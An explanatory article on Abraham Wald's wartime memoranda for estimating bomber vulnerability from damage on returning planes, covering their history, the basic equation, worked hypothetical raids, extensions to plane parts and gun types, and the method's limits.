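# Abraham Wald's memoranda on estimating aircraft vulnerability from surviving planes

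## The wartime memoranda and their basic equation

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald wrote eight memoranda on how to estimate aircraft vulnerability when only the planes that returned could be inspected. Vulnerability here means the chance that a single hit, on the whole plane or on a named part, brings the plane down. Wald wrote the memoranda for the Statistical Research Group (SRG), a wartime group of statisticians at Columbia University. They did not become public until 1980, when the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organization serving the US Navy, issued them together as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*.

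The memoranda have become a standard illustration of survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by only the members that survived to be observed. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) gives the example of mutual funds. The average return of funds now on the market overstates the industry's performance because many funds that did badly have closed or merged. With aircraft, the missing members are the planes that were shot down. Every bullet hole on a returning bomber is a hit it survived, so a record of those holes contains no fatal hits. Most people who have heard of the work know it through a story about where to put armor, but the memoranda are mostly algebra. In them, Wald showed how to get a usable estimate of vulnerability by also using the number of planes that failed to return.

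### Wald and the Statistical Research Group

Wald (1902–1950) was born to a Jewish family in Kolozsvár, Hungary (now Cluj, Romania). He took his doctorate in Vienna in 1931 and, according to MacTutor's *Abraham Wald*, published 21 papers on geometry by 1937 while earning his living as mathematics tutor to a banker, whose interests drew him into economics. He left Austria in the summer of 1938, after the Nazi invasion, when the Cowles Commission invited him to do econometric research in the United States. By September he was studying statistics under Harold Hotelling at Columbia, where he joined the faculty in 1941. His best-known wartime work is sequential analysis, a way of testing goods in which the inspector may stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. He died in a plane crash in India.

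The SRG began as an attempt to make sense of British mathematical work on air combat. L. B. C. Cunningham, who headed a small section of mathematicians under the Ministry of Aircraft Production, had built a theory of combat in which both sides fire at once, which made it possible to compare weapons by their effect on the outcome. Warren Weaver, who ran American research on the aiming of guns, admired Cunningham's papers and showed them to Army and Navy officers until, "in self defense", they suggested that he digest and simplify them. According to *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America*, a historical study of this work, Weaver approached Hotelling in the summer of 1942, and Hotelling referred him to two former students, W. Allen Wallis and Jacob Wolfowitz. They became the core of the new group, with Wallis as its director.

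The SRG's first new application of Cunningham's theory was to determine whether a fighter attacking a bomber from behind does better with eight .50-caliber guns or four 20 mm guns. The statisticians compared them under five assumptions about vulnerability. The .50-caliber guns did better under four, and the 20 mm guns had a 20 percent advantage under the fifth. Weaver called the study "necessarily inconclusive", though he thought it had made clear what information a conclusive answer would need. Vulnerability was one of the missing quantities, and Wald's memoranda give a method for estimating it from combat records.

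When the government reorganized its war research at the end of 1942, Weaver became chief of a new Applied Mathematics Panel (AMP), and the SRG worked under contract to it. The Panel was part of the National Defense Research Committee, a unit of the civilian Office of Scientific Research and Development. In its summary of the Panel's work, the National Defense Research Committee (1946) named Hotelling as official investigator on the Columbia contract and Wallis as director, and listed its subjects as air combat analysis, torpedo tactics, acceptance inspection and related problems. The Panel took on about two hundred studies, roughly half at the direct request of the armed services. The SRG's staff included the economists Milton Friedman and George Stigler, and about thirty young women, mostly mathematics graduates of Hunter or Vassar, did its computing.

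### The eight memoranda

Each of Wald's papers carries two serial numbers, one from the SRG and one from the Panel. The papers appear in the reprint as Parts I to VIII.

| Part | SRG memo | AMP memo | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | 85 | 76.1 | The equation that the survival chances must satisfy |
| II | 87 | 76.2 | The highest possible chance that a given number of hits downs a plane |
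| III | 88 | 76.3 | A quicker approximation to the result of Part II |
| IV | 89 | 76.4 | Lower and upper limits under further restrictions |
| V | 96 | 76.5 | Vulnerability of separate parts of the plane |
| VI | 103 | 76.6 | Sampling errors |
| VII | 109 | 76.7 | Further remarks, including an extension of Part V to different guns |
| VIII | 126 | 76.8 | Vulnerability to different types of gun |

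The mathematician Bill Casselman, who reviewed the available evidence in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, dates the originals to around 1943. The serial numbers allow a slightly closer guess. SRG memo 102, on torpedo attacks, is dated November 1, 1943, in the National Defense Research Committee's bibliography, and memos 190 and 266 both date from July 1944. If the group numbered its papers roughly in order, Wald had finished the first five parts by the beginning of November 1943, wrote Part VI at about that time, and completed Part VIII before July 1944. The last one or two may therefore belong to early 1944. But the numbering is a loose guide at best, since memos 190 and 266 date from the same month despite being 76 numbers apart.

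The papers survived by luck. Wallis had collected loose material when the SRG closed its office in 1946, and he found the box around 1980 while moving out of his house in Rochester, New York. He took it to Phil DePoy, director of the Operations Evaluation Group at the Center for Naval Analyses, and asked whether anything in it was worth saving. DePoy told Casselman that he read everything, decided that most of it was not worth preserving, and kept only a package of items by Wald. He published them "with some minimal editing" in July 1980.

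DePoy remembered the visit as coming after Wallis had moved to Washington to become under secretary of state for economic affairs, but this must be wrong. A chapter on Wallis from the publisher O'Reilly dates that appointment to President Reagan's administration, which began in January 1981. The center's catalog dates its reprint of Wald's memoranda to July 7, 1980, so the box changed hands before Wallis took the State Department job. The earlier date also fits a June 1980 note by Wallis, quoted by Conversable Economist, which mentions that arrangements for publishing the memoranda are in place, "although the form and place are yet undecided".

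In the covering note to the reprint, DePoy mentions that some copies of the original memoranda had been available and that analysts had already applied the method to data from the wars in Korea and Vietnam. About a year after the reprint, DePoy asked Marc Mangel to prepare a version for publication, which led to the guide to the memoranda that Mangel and Francisco Samaniego published in 1984.

### What the method needs

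The data are modest. An analyst must know N, the number of planes that took part in combat, and for each number of hits i the number A_i of planes that returned with exactly i hits. Dividing by N gives the shares a_0, a_1, a_2 and so on. Whatever is left over is L, the share of planes lost:

a_0 + a_1 + … + a_n = 1 − L

Here n is the largest number of hits found on any returning plane. The analyst knows nothing about the lost planes except how many there were. This first calculation doesn't use the position of the hits, which Wald considers only later, when he analyzes separate parts of the plane.

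Wald ignores sampling error, treating N as if it were infinite, so that each observed share equals the true one. He also assumes that enemy hits, rather than fuel shortage or engine failure, brought down every lost plane. Finally, he needs an upper limit on the number of hits a plane can receive. He proves that under his assumptions this limit is n, because if some planes had taken more than n hits, a few of them would have returned.

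None of the figures in the worked examples comes from combat records. The example in Part I opens with "Let N = 400", and a second example gives only round proportions, without numbers of planes. The figures in Part VIII look much more like those of a real operation, with 1,000 planes dispatched, 634 reaching the objective and 32 lost, but Wald calls them "hypothetical data". The examples illustrate the arithmetic and provide no evidence of how vulnerable any actual bomber was.

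### Deriving the equation with dummy bullets

The unknowns are chances of survival. Let q_i be the chance that a plane survives its i-th hit, given that it survived the earlier ones, and let p_i = 1 − q_i be the chance that the i-th hit downs it. The chance of surviving i hits in all is then

Q_i = q_1 × q_2 × … × q_i

Wald first derives his equation in a page or two of algebra, then gives a shorter derivation that he calls simpler. He supposes that the enemy had fired dummy bullets, which hit a plane without damaging it. Every plane would then have returned, and the analyst could have counted the hits on all of them. Let b_j be the share of planes that would have returned with exactly j hits. Since every plane is counted, the shares b_0, b_1, …, b_n add up to 1.

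Now put the live ammunition back. Of the planes due to receive j hits, a share Q_j survives them all and returns, and these are exactly the planes the analyst sees with j holes. So a_j = Q_j × b_j, or

b_j = a_j / Q_j

Planes that no bullet touches come home in either case, which makes b_0 equal to a_0. Adding up the b_j for one hit or more must therefore give 1 − a_0, and this is the basic equation:

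Σ a_j / Q_j = 1 − a_0  (summing over j from 1 to n)

The right side and every a_j on the left are known. Dividing by Q_j scales each group of survivors up to the size it would have had if no planes had been lost. The correction is largest for the planes with the most hits, since they are the least likely to return.

There is one equation and there are n unknowns, so in general many sets of survival chances fit the same data. Wald's way out in Part I is the independence assumption: earlier hits do not change the chance of surviving the next one, so every q_i equals a single q. Then Q_j is simply q^j, and the equation becomes

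Σ a_j / q^j = 1 − a_0

If the enemy shot down at least one plane, exactly one value of q between 0 and 1 satisfies this equation. The sum on the left is very large near q = 0 and falls steadily as q rises, because every term shrinks. At q = 1 it equals the share of planes that returned with damage, which is less than 1 − a_0 by the share lost, so the sum passes through 1 − a_0 exactly once. Parts II to IV cover the case where independence fails and damaged planes are easier to bring down, so that the data only set limits on the Q_i.

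### The raid of 400 planes

In Wald's first example 400 planes go into combat. Of these, 320 return without a scratch, and 32, 20, 4, 2 and 2 return with one, two, three, four and five hits. That makes 380, so 20 planes are lost. Divided by 400, the counts become shares: 80 percent of the planes return unhit (a_0), 8 percent with one hit (a_1), 5 percent with two, 1 percent with three, and half a percent each with four and with five. The equation then reads

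.08/q + .05/q² + .01/q³ + .005/q⁴ + .005/q⁵ = .20

Wald multiplies through by q⁵ and solves the resulting polynomial by successive approximation, using a procedure written for desk calculating machines. A starting guess of q = 1 leads to .901, then to .859, and after two more steps the value settles at .851. Each hit therefore has a .149 chance of downing the plane. Casselman points out that the data are too coarse to justify the third decimal, so q should be read as .85.

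We can now use q to fill in the imaginary raid. Thirty-two planes came back with one hit, and these are 85.1 percent of those due to receive one hit, so there must have been 32/.851 = 37.6 such planes, of which 5.6 were lost. For two hits, the chance of survival is .851² = .724, which gives 27.6 planes and 7.6 losses. The same calculation for the other groups gives the third and fourth columns below.

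| Hits | Planes returned | Planes due to take this many hits | Lost planes, by hits they would have taken | Lost planes, by the hit that downed them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 320 | 320 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 32 | 37.6 | 5.6 | 11.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 27.6 | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 4 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 2 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| All | 380 | 400 | 20 | 20 |

The entries are rounded, so a column may differ from its total by a tenth. The losses in the fourth column total 20 because q was chosen to meet that condition. Counting hits only on the survivors also understates the enemy's fire. Damaged planes that returned had 1.7 hits on average, whereas the 80 planes that were hit would have averaged about 1.9 if none had been shot down.

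The last column classifies planes by the hit that downed them, while the fourth classifies them by the number of hits they were due to take. A plane due to take four hits but downed by the first appears under four in the fourth column, because dummy bullets would have left four hits on it, and under one in the last column. Wald writes x_i for the planes downed by the i-th hit as a share of all planes in combat. A share of .20 of the planes take a first hit, and .149 of them are downed by it, so x_1 = .030. Subtracting those planes and the .08 that returned with a single hit leaves about .090 of the original force to take a second hit, and .149 of that gives x_2 = .013. In the same way, x_3 = .004, x_4 = .002 and x_5 = .001. These shares sum to .05, which is again the 20 lost planes. The first hit therefore causes well over half of the losses, even though fewer than six of the lost planes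 were due to take only one hit.

Casselman, who found the dummy-bullet argument "a bit obscure", gives another derivation that uses only hits the planes actually received. It starts with the two planes that returned with five hits, the most of any, and works backward. If q, the proportion of planes that survive each hit, is .851, then 2/.851, or about 2.4 planes, took a fifth hit. The planes that survived a fourth hit are those 2.4 plus the 2 that returned with four, and dividing their number by .851 gives 5.1 planes that took a fourth hit. In the same way, 10.7 planes took a third, 36.1 a second and 80 a first. Eighty is correct, since 320 of the 400 planes were never hit. A q of .9 would give only 72 planes, and .8 would give 90. The basic equation combines these divisions into a single equation.

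The dummy-bullet argument assumes that planes due for many hits are as likely to survive any given hit as planes due for few. Casselman's backward count also has the advantage of not needing this assumption, provided q_i is read as the share of planes that survived an i-th hit among those that actually took one.

In the backward count, adding up the planes that took a first, second, third, fourth and fifth hit gives about 134 hits in all. The returning planes carry 102 of these, and the 20 lost planes each took one fatal hit, which leaves about 12 hits that lost planes took before the fatal one. Wald's 14.9 percent is the 20 fatal hits divided by 134. Leaving out the 12 earlier hits would give 20 in 122, or 16.4 percent, which is too high.

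In Wald's second example, 30 percent of the planes return unhit, and 20, 10, 10, 5 and 5 percent return with one, two, three, four and five hits. The remaining 20 percent are lost, four times the loss rate of the first raid, but q is .87, almost the same as before. The planes in the second raid were much more likely to be hit, and Wald remarks that this has no bearing on how likely a plane is to go down once it is hit. A raw loss rate combines the chance of being hit with the chance of going down after a hit. The equation treats all hits the same, so q does not distinguish a bullet through the engine from one through the wingtip.

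## Finding the vulnerable parts of a plane

In Part V, Wald divides the plane into parts, each about equally vulnerable throughout, and looks for q(i), the chance that a plane survives a hit on part i. This is different from q_i, which refers to the i-th hit. Parts VII and VIII both extend the method, though Casselman counts only one memorandum on the sections of a plane.

### Why the survivors' damage is not enough

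Wald shows with a small example that the positions of the holes on returning planes aren't enough to identify the vulnerable parts. Suppose a plane has only two parts, and every hole on every returning plane is in part 1. Perhaps the enemy's bullets never reach part 2, or perhaps every hit there is fatal, so no plane with a hole in part 2 comes home. Both explanations fit the record, but they imply opposite things about part 2. Inspecting more survivors wouldn't show which is right, and neither would counting the lost planes, since in the first case hits on part 1 could have brought them all down.

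Returning planes may have few holes in a part because few bullets strike it or because planes hit there seldom return. The number of holes depends on the product of the share of hits that land on the part and the chance that a plane survives them, so an analyst needs an estimate of one from another source to work out the other.

Wald takes γ(i), the share of all hits that land on part i, including hits on planes that never came back, from a source outside the data on returning planes. It might come from the known dispersion of the enemy's guns, or from an experiment in which gunners fire dummy bullets at a plane and someone records where they strike. His worked example uses a simpler method, setting γ(i) equal to the part's share of the plane's exposed area. In a footnote, he defines this as the area seen from the direction of attack, or from some average direction if the attack shifts during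 the fight.

Wallis later wrote, in a passage that Casselman quotes, that Wald had "good evidence" for supposing that enemy fire was spread evenly over the aircraft. Part V lists the use of area among the assumptions of the example but doesn't present that evidence.

### Comparing two shares

The other share, δ(i), is the number of hits found on part i of the returning planes divided by the number found on all their parts.

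Imagine 1,000 hits. Of these, 1,000 × γ(i) land on part i, and planes survive a fraction q(i) of them. Over the whole plane they survive 1,000 × q. Part i's share of the survived hits is therefore

δ(i) = γ(i) × q(i) / q

and rearranging gives Wald's formula:

q(i) = [δ(i) / γ(i)] × q

If a part has its expected share of the holes, a hit there is as dangerous as an average hit. A hit is more dangerous than average if the part has fewer holes than expected, and less dangerous if it has more. Combining these comparisons with the whole-plane q, which comes from the basic equation, gives the actual chance of surviving a hit to each part.

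Inspectors can't count the hits that lost planes took before the fatal one. Under the independence assumption this doesn't matter, because those hits fall on the plane's parts in the same proportions as the hits on returning planes. Without the assumption, the analyst has to consider each combination of hits, such as two on the engines and one on the fuselage, and compare how often it appears on returning planes with how often dummy bullets would produce it. Wald gives the formula for this case, but his numerical example assumes independence.

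### The raid with 359 survivors

In that example, 400 planes set out, 359 return and 41 are lost. Of the survivors, 240 have no hits, 68 have one, 29 have two, 12 have three and 10 have four, for a total of 202 hits. Wald gives q as .850. The root of his printed equation is closer to .846, but the difference changes the results below by at most half a percentage point.

The fifth column below is an addition to Wald's figures. It divides the 202 hits among the parts in proportion to their area.

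| Part | Exposed area (sq. ft.) | γ(i) | Hits found | Hits expected from area | δ(i) | q(i) | Vulnerability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two engines | 35 | .269 | 39 | 54.4 | .193 | .61 | .39 |
| Fuselage | 45 | .346 | 78 | 69.9 | .386 | .95 | .05 |
| Fuel system | 20 | .154 | 31 | 31.1 | .154 | .85 | .15 |
| Other parts | 30 | .231 | 54 | 46.6 | .267 | .98 | .02 |
| Whole plane | 130 | 1 | 202 | 202 | 1 | .85 | .15 |

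For the engines, the formula gives .193/.269 × .850 = .61, so a hit on an engine has a .39 chance of bringing the plane down.

Holes per square foot put the parts in the same order as these results, from most to least vulnerable, with 1.1 for the engines, 1.55 for the fuel system, 1.7 for the fuselage and 1.8 for the rest. The raw number of holes is a poor guide because it ignores the parts' areas. The fuselage has the most holes, yet a hit there is fatal only one time in twenty. The fuel system has the fewest, but it is no more vulnerable than the plane as a whole. The engines have eight more holes than the fuel system, but given their larger area, they should have had 23 more than the fuel system.

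The table also implies what brought down the 41 missing planes. Fatal engine hits make up .269 × .39, or about .105, of all hits, while fatal hits of every kind make up .15. Engine hits therefore account for about 29 of the losses, compared with six for the fuel system, five for the fuselage and one for everything else.

These estimates depend on γ(i). If the engines had made up 25 of the 130 square feet instead of 35, their 39 holes would have been almost exactly the expected number, and the engines' estimated vulnerability would have been .15, the average for the plane. An error in the assumed angle of attack could easily cause a change of that size, and it would be detectable from the record of holes only if it was large enough to give an impossible answer. "Other parts" have 1.16 times as many holes as their area predicts, so any q above about .86 would give them a survival chance greater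 than 1. Part V uses this ceiling as an additional restriction on the estimates, and Part VIII is based on it.

### When the angle of attack changes

In Part VII, a set of miscellaneous remarks, Wald explains why separate estimates for the parts are useful even if the aim is only to predict losses. The whole-plane q is an average of the q(i), weighted by the share of hits each part takes, so it changes with the angle of attack even when each part's vulnerability stays the same. If the enemy in the raid above had attacked from an angle at which the engines took 10 percent of the hits instead of 27, with the fuselage taking the difference, the vulnerability of the whole plane would have been about .09 instead of .15. A forecast based on the old q would have greatly overestimated the losses.

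A shifting angle also makes γ(i) hard to estimate. Wald shows that the record still provides a lower limit on q(i) when γ(i) is completely unknown. He treats every other part of the plane as invulnerable, which blames part i for all the losses and so makes it look at least as dangerous as it really is. He then applies the basic equation to the hits on part i alone:

Σ a*_r / q^r = 1 − a*_0  (summing over r from 1 to n)

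Here a*_r is the share of all planes that returned with exactly r hits on part i. A plane that returned with hits only on other parts counts as unhit.

Wald gives no numbers for this, but some can be calculated from the 359-survivor raid. If the 39 engine hits were on 39 different planes, the equation becomes 39/q = 39 + 41, which gives a lower limit of .49 for q. Planes with two or more engine hits would raise this limit slightly. The vulnerability of the engines is therefore at most .51, whatever the angle of attack, compared with the estimate of .39 based on area. The limit on q can't be used to rank the parts, however, because it depends on the number of holes. Calculated the same way, it is .66 for the fuselage and .43 for the fuel system, so the fuel system has the lowest limit even though the engines are more vulnerable. Wald expects the limit to be useful when both γ(i) and q(i) are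 well above zero, meaning that the part takes many hits and planes survive most of them.

In *Gone with the Planes*, Fe (2022) considers the memoranda a forerunner of partial identification, an approach associated with the econometrician Charles Manski. Researchers use it to find the range of values that the data allow when the data can't determine a single value. This part of Wald's work fits that description well.

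### Separating the guns

A shell from a 20-mm cannon does more damage than a machine-gun bullet, so a plane's vulnerability depends on the type of gun as well as the part hit. Part VII suggests treating each combination of part and gun as a separate part. For example, an engine hit by flak (anti-aircraft fire from the ground) and an engine hit by a cannon shell count as two different parts. The earlier formula applies unchanged, but the analyst now needs γ(i, j), the share of all hits that land on part i and come from gun j. This share depends on how much the enemy used each gun, which the analyst usually doesn't know.

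Part VIII manages with less. It requires only γ(i|j), the share of gun j's own hits that land on part i, which the analyst can estimate from the usual angle of fire. Inspectors supply the matching δ(i|j) by recording which type of ammunition made each hole. Within one gun's hits, the earlier formula becomes

q(i, j) = [δ(i|j) / γ(i|j)] × q(j)

where q(j) is the chance that a plane survives a hit from gun j, wherever it lands. The basic equation can't provide q(j), because nobody knows which gun shot down each missing plane.

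Wald finds an upper limit instead. Since q(i, j) can't exceed 1, q(j) can't exceed γ(i|j)/δ(i|j) for any part. He calls the smallest of these ratios ρ(j). It belongs to the part with the greatest surplus of holes over the expected number. If that part were completely invulnerable to gun j, q(j) would equal ρ(j). Few parts are, so Wald adds an assumption:

q(j) = λ × ρ(j), with the same λ for every gun

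Wald assumes that the chance of surviving a hit on the part of the plane least vulnerable to a given gun, λ, is the same for every gun. For example, a plane hit by flak in the part least vulnerable to flak is exactly as likely to survive as one hit by cannon fire in the part least vulnerable to cannon fire. Wald thinks the error from this assumption is "perhaps not serious".

The value of λ follows from the whole-plane q. Let δ(j) be gun j's share of the holes on returning planes. Any value of λ implies a share of all hits for each gun, namely δ(j) × q / [λ × ρ(j)], and these shares must add up to 1. Hence

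λ = q × Σ δ(j)/ρ(j)  (summing over the guns)

### The raid of 634 planes

In Part VIII, Wald uses the hypothetical raid in which 634 planes reach the objective and 32 are lost. Of the 602 that return, 386 have no hits, 120 have one, 47 have two, 22 have three, 16 have four and 11 have five. The basic equation gives q = .930. To calculate the expected hits, Wald assumes that flak comes on average from 45 degrees in front of and below the plane, and cannon and machine-gun fire from head-on. The forward fuselage is the area where a hit would endanger the pilot or co-pilot.

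The table shows the 399 hits found on the survivors. The numbers in brackets are the hits expected from each gun if hits fell in proportion to the exposed area.

| | Forward fuselage | Engine | Fuel system | Remainder | All parts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flak | 17 (17.1) | 25 (27.0) | 50 (51.2) | 202 (198.7) | 294 |
| 20-mm cannon | 8 (7.2) | 7 (12.4) | 17 (15.2) | 18 (15.3) | 50 |
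| 7.9-mm machine gun | 7 (7.9) | 13 (13.6) | 17 (16.7) | 18 (16.8) | 55 |

For all three guns the smallest ratio of expected to observed hits is in the remainder. It gives ρ = .984 for flak, .850 for the cannon and .936 for the machine gun. The formula for λ then gives .970, and multiplying by ρ gives survival chances of .955, .825 and .908 for a hit from each gun. For a cannon shell in the engine, the last step is .140/.248 × .825 = .466, or a vulnerability of .534. Wald's full results are:

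| Vulnerability to a hit | Forward fuselage | Engine | Fuel system | Remainder | Part unspecified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flak | .045 | .118 | .067 | .029 | .045 |
| 20-mm cannon | .077 | .534 | .074 | .029 | .175 |
| 7.9-mm machine gun | .194 | .136 | .074 | .030 | .092 |
| Gun unspecified | .114 | .179 | .074 | .038 | .070 |

Flak made nearly three quarters of the holes, but a flak hit is the least likely to be fatal. The results imply that about 72 percent of the hits came from flak and 14 percent each from the cannon and the machine gun. On those figures, flak brought down about 15 of the 32 lost planes, the cannon 11 and the machine gun six. The cannon thus caused about a third of the losses but made only an eighth of the holes on the survivors.

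The figures for the remainder are nearly identical because of the assumption about λ, so they provide no evidence that a cannon shell and a machine-gun bullet do equal harm there. Wald calculated the bottom row separately by the method of Part V, with his own assumed values of γ(i) for all guns together. It is therefore not an average of the rows above it, and its figure for the remainder, .038, is higher than the figure for any of the three guns. If he had used the division of hits that Part VIII implies, the row would read about .09, .23, .07 and .03, with .07 for the whole plane. The engine would still be the most vulnerable part, by a wider margin.

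The highest figure, .534 for the vulnerability of an engine to a cannon shell, barely depends on the assumption about λ. The limit that q(j) can't exceed ρ(j) is enough to show that this vulnerability is at least .52. But the estimate rests on only seven hits, as does the second-highest figure, .194 for a machine-gun bullet in the forward fuselage. Counts this small can easily vary by two or three by chance.

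Adding a single hit to each of these cells shows how much that matters. With eight cannon hits on the engine instead of seven, and everything else recalculated, .534 falls to about .47, which is still by far the highest figure in the table. The seven hits fell well short of the expected 12.4, so one more doesn't change the engine's ranking.

An eighth machine-gun hit on the forward fuselage has a much larger effect. The estimated vulnerability drops from .194 to about .08, below the estimates for machine-gun and flak hits on the engine. With six hits, it would have been about .31. The expected number of hits was 7.9 and the observed number was seven, so the cockpit's apparent weakness comes from a shortfall of less than one hit. The original estimate was also odd because it made a machine-gun bullet in the cockpit more than twice as dangerous as a cannon shell there, although cannon hits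 were nearly twice as dangerous over the plane as a whole. With the extra hit, the estimates for the two guns are equal for the cockpit.

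## How far the estimates can be trusted

All the vulnerability figures so far depend on q, which depends on Wald's assumptions. He relaxed the independence assumption in Parts II to IV and allowed for sampling error in Part VI, but he assumed throughout that enemy fire brought down every missing plane.

### If hits weaken a plane

A twin-engine bomber may get home on one engine, but not if a later hit stops the other. To allow for damage of this kind, Wald replaces independence in Part II with a weaker condition, that each hit is at least as dangerous as the one before:

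q_1 ≥ q_2 ≥ … ≥ q_n

The basic equation still holds, but many sets of q_i now satisfy it. Wald therefore looks for the lowest possible value of each Q_i, the chance of surviving i hits.

For a single hit, the lowest possible chance of survival is the q Wald found under independence, which is .851 in the raid where 20 of 400 planes fail to return. If q_1 were lower, all the later q_i would also be below .851, and the equation would imply more than 20 losses. So the first hit has at most a .149 chance of downing a plane.

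The worst case for five hits is that all 20 missing planes went down on their fifth hit. Two planes returned with five hits, so 22 would have taken a fifth hit and Q_5 would be 2/22, or .091.

The limits for two, three and four hits are harder to calculate, because Wald has to solve several equations for each. In Part III he offers a shortcut. He supposes that the first few hits are harmless and all later ones equally dangerous, calculates Q_i for each possible number of harmless hits, and takes the lowest result. For three hits this gives .521, close to the exact limit of .517.

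The table compares Wald's limits with the values under independence. The third column, added to his figures, shows a milder weakening in which each q_i is 5 percent lower than the one before.

| Hits | Lowest possible chance of surviving them | Chance if q_i falls 5% with each hit | Chance under independence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | .851 | .887 | .851 |
| 2 | .721 | .747 | .724 |
| 3 | .517 | .598 | .616 |
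| 4 | .282 | .455 | .524 |
| 5 | .091 | .329 | .446 |

For one or two hits, the independence figures are close to the lower limit on the chance of survival, so they can't be much too optimistic even if earlier hits weaken a plane. Of the 60 damaged planes that returned, 52 had only one or two hits. But for five hits, the independence figure is nearly five times the lower limit.

The five limits can't all be true of the same plane, since each comes from a different pattern of weakening. If they were all true, about 42 planes would have been lost in the raid instead of 20.

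Under weakening, survival chances can also be higher than under independence. The pattern in which the first four hits are harmless fits the data perfectly, so the chance of surviving one, two, three or four hits could be as high as 1. But the chance of surviving five hits can be no higher than .446, the independence figure. Independence therefore gives the lowest chance of surviving one hit that weakening allows, and the highest chance of surviving five. It also attributes about 12 of the 20 losses to the first hit, the most possible under weakening.

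Wald writes that we can "certainly assume" that the q_i never rise. This is hard to dispute for any one plane, but q_i is an average over all the planes that take an i-th hit, and some may be tougher than others. Suppose that half the planes have a .95 chance of surviving any hit and the other half have a .75 chance. The average is .85 on the first hit. More of the fragile planes go down, so the average is .862 among planes that take a second hit. The q_i then rise even though no plane gets stronger, and the true q_1 may be below Wald's lower limit.

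### Limiting how fast a plane weakens

The limits in Part III are wide because they allow a plane to go from unharmed to almost certainly doomed in a single hit. In Part IV, Wald restricts how much the survival chance can change from one hit to the next:

λ_1 q_j ≤ q_{j+1} ≤ λ_2 q_j

These λs are unrelated to the λ in Part VIII. In Wald's example λ_1 is .80 and λ_2 is .90, so each hit lowers the chance of surviving the next by 10 to 20 percent. He applies them to a new hypothetical raid in which 78 percent of the planes return unhit, 7, 4, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 percent return with one, two, three, four and five hits respectively, and 9 percent are missing.

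The third column below gives Wald's results. The other two columns are additions, calculated from the same data by his earlier methods.

| Hits | Range if hits may weaken the plane | Range with λ_1 = .80 and λ_2 = .90 | Value under independence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | .76–1 | .84–.97 | .76 |
| 2 | .57–1 | .64–.76 | .57 |
| 3 | .37–1 | .43–.48 | .44 |
| 4 | .19–1 | .23–.28 | .33 |
| 5 | .05–.25 | .09–.15 | .25 |

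The ranges are much narrower, mostly because of the λs. Setting λ_2 at .90 assumes that every hit weakens the plane by at least 10 percent, which rules out independence. That is why the independence value lies outside Wald's range in every row but one. He describes the λs as prior knowledge but doesn't explain where an analyst would get them. They can't be estimated from the combat record, though an engineer's guess or a firing trial might supply them.

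The record can still rule out some rates of weakening. If the first hit were harmless and each later hit lowered the survival chance by 20 percent, the raid that lost 20 planes would have lost 31. The planes therefore cannot have weakened that fast with every hit, whatever the value of q_1.

### Chance in a raid of 500 planes

In Part VI, Wald goes back to independence and asks how far q might be off because the raid is finite. He again imagines dummy bullets and treats b_i, the share of planes due to take i hits, as fixed. Each of these planes has a chance q^i of returning, so the number that do return varies like the number of heads in a series of tosses of a biased coin. On average a_i/q^i equals b_i, and the sum of these terms equals 1 − a_0. In any one raid the sum will be a little too high or too low. Wald estimates its standard deviation, the typical size of the miss, as

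σ = √[ Σ a_i(1 − q^i) / (N q^{2i}) ]

Wald's example has 500 planes. Of these, 400 return unhit, 40 return with one hit, 25 with two, 5 with three, 3 with four and 2 with five, and 25 are missing. The basic equation gives q = .850, and the sum on its left side has a standard deviation σ of .0123. If that sum follows a normal distribution, it falls within 1.96σ, or about .024, of its average 95 percent of the time. Wald therefore solves the equation again with .176 and .224 on the right side instead of .20, which gives .912 and .801 as the 95 percent confidence limits for q. The 99 percent limits are .935 and .787.

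A hit could be fatal anywhere from 9 to 20 percent of the time. That is a wide range for a force of 500 bombers, and because σ is inversely proportional to the square root of N, halving the range would take about 2,000 bombers. The same calculation for the 400-plane raid gives limits of about .80 and .92 for the probability of surviving a hit. Wald gives no confidence limits for separate parts of the plane, where the counts are even smaller.

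The calculation also leaves out any planes due to take more than five hits. Wald argues that if there had been many of them, at least some would very probably have returned. This is true of a large group, but a few such planes could all have been lost. With q at .85, a plane due to take six hits has a .38 chance of getting back, so three such planes would all be lost about a quarter of the time. If that had happened here, the correct q would be about .864, a small error compared with the confidence limits.

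The limits in Part III make no allowance for chance. The lowest, .091 for five hits, depends on the only two planes that returned with that many. If one of those had also gone down, the limit would have been 1/22, or .045.

Treating q_i as the proportion of planes that actually survived an i-th hit, as Casselman's backward count does, avoids sampling error. Wald suggests this himself in Part VII. But it is then very hard to believe that the q_i are all equal. In the 20-loss raid, two planes survived a fifth hit, so q_5 must have been 2/2, 2/3, 2/4 or a smaller fraction, and can't have been .851, the value obtained by assuming equal q_i.

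### Planes lost for other reasons

Wald blames enemy fire for every missing plane, but as Casselman points out, mechanical failure also killed aircrew during the war.

If 4 of the 20 planes missing from the first raid were never hit, the number of unhit planes would rise from 320 to 324. The right side of the equation would then fall from .20 to .19, and q would rise from .851 to about .875, so the chance that a hit is fatal would drop from .149 to about .125. If 10 of the 20 were never hit, q would be about .915.

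Counting accidental losses as planes shot down always makes the plane look more vulnerable to gunfire than it is. A larger raid doesn't reduce this error, because the proportion of accidents stays the same. The remedy is to estimate the accident rate separately, perhaps from unopposed flights, and subtract those losses first. Even then, some damaged planes will have crashed for unrelated reasons, and the equation will count them as shot down.

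### Why the data can't test independence

Mangel and Samaniego published a guide to the memoranda, "Abraham Wald's Work on Aircraft Survivability", in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in 1984. Casselman calls it "very valuable". Like Wald, they use the raid of 400 planes, start with the case where all the q_i are equal, and derive the basic equation using dummy bullets.

One standard test of an estimate like Wald's q is whether it is the maximum likelihood estimate, the value that makes the observed data most probable. We can settle this by comparing the number of free quantities in the data with the number in the model. Each plane either returns with 0 to n hits or goes missing, so there are n + 2 possible outcomes. The shares of planes with each outcome add up to 1, so n + 1 of them are free to vary. The model also has n + 1 free unknowns. These are q and n of the shares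 b_0 to b_n, since those n + 1 shares also add up to 1.

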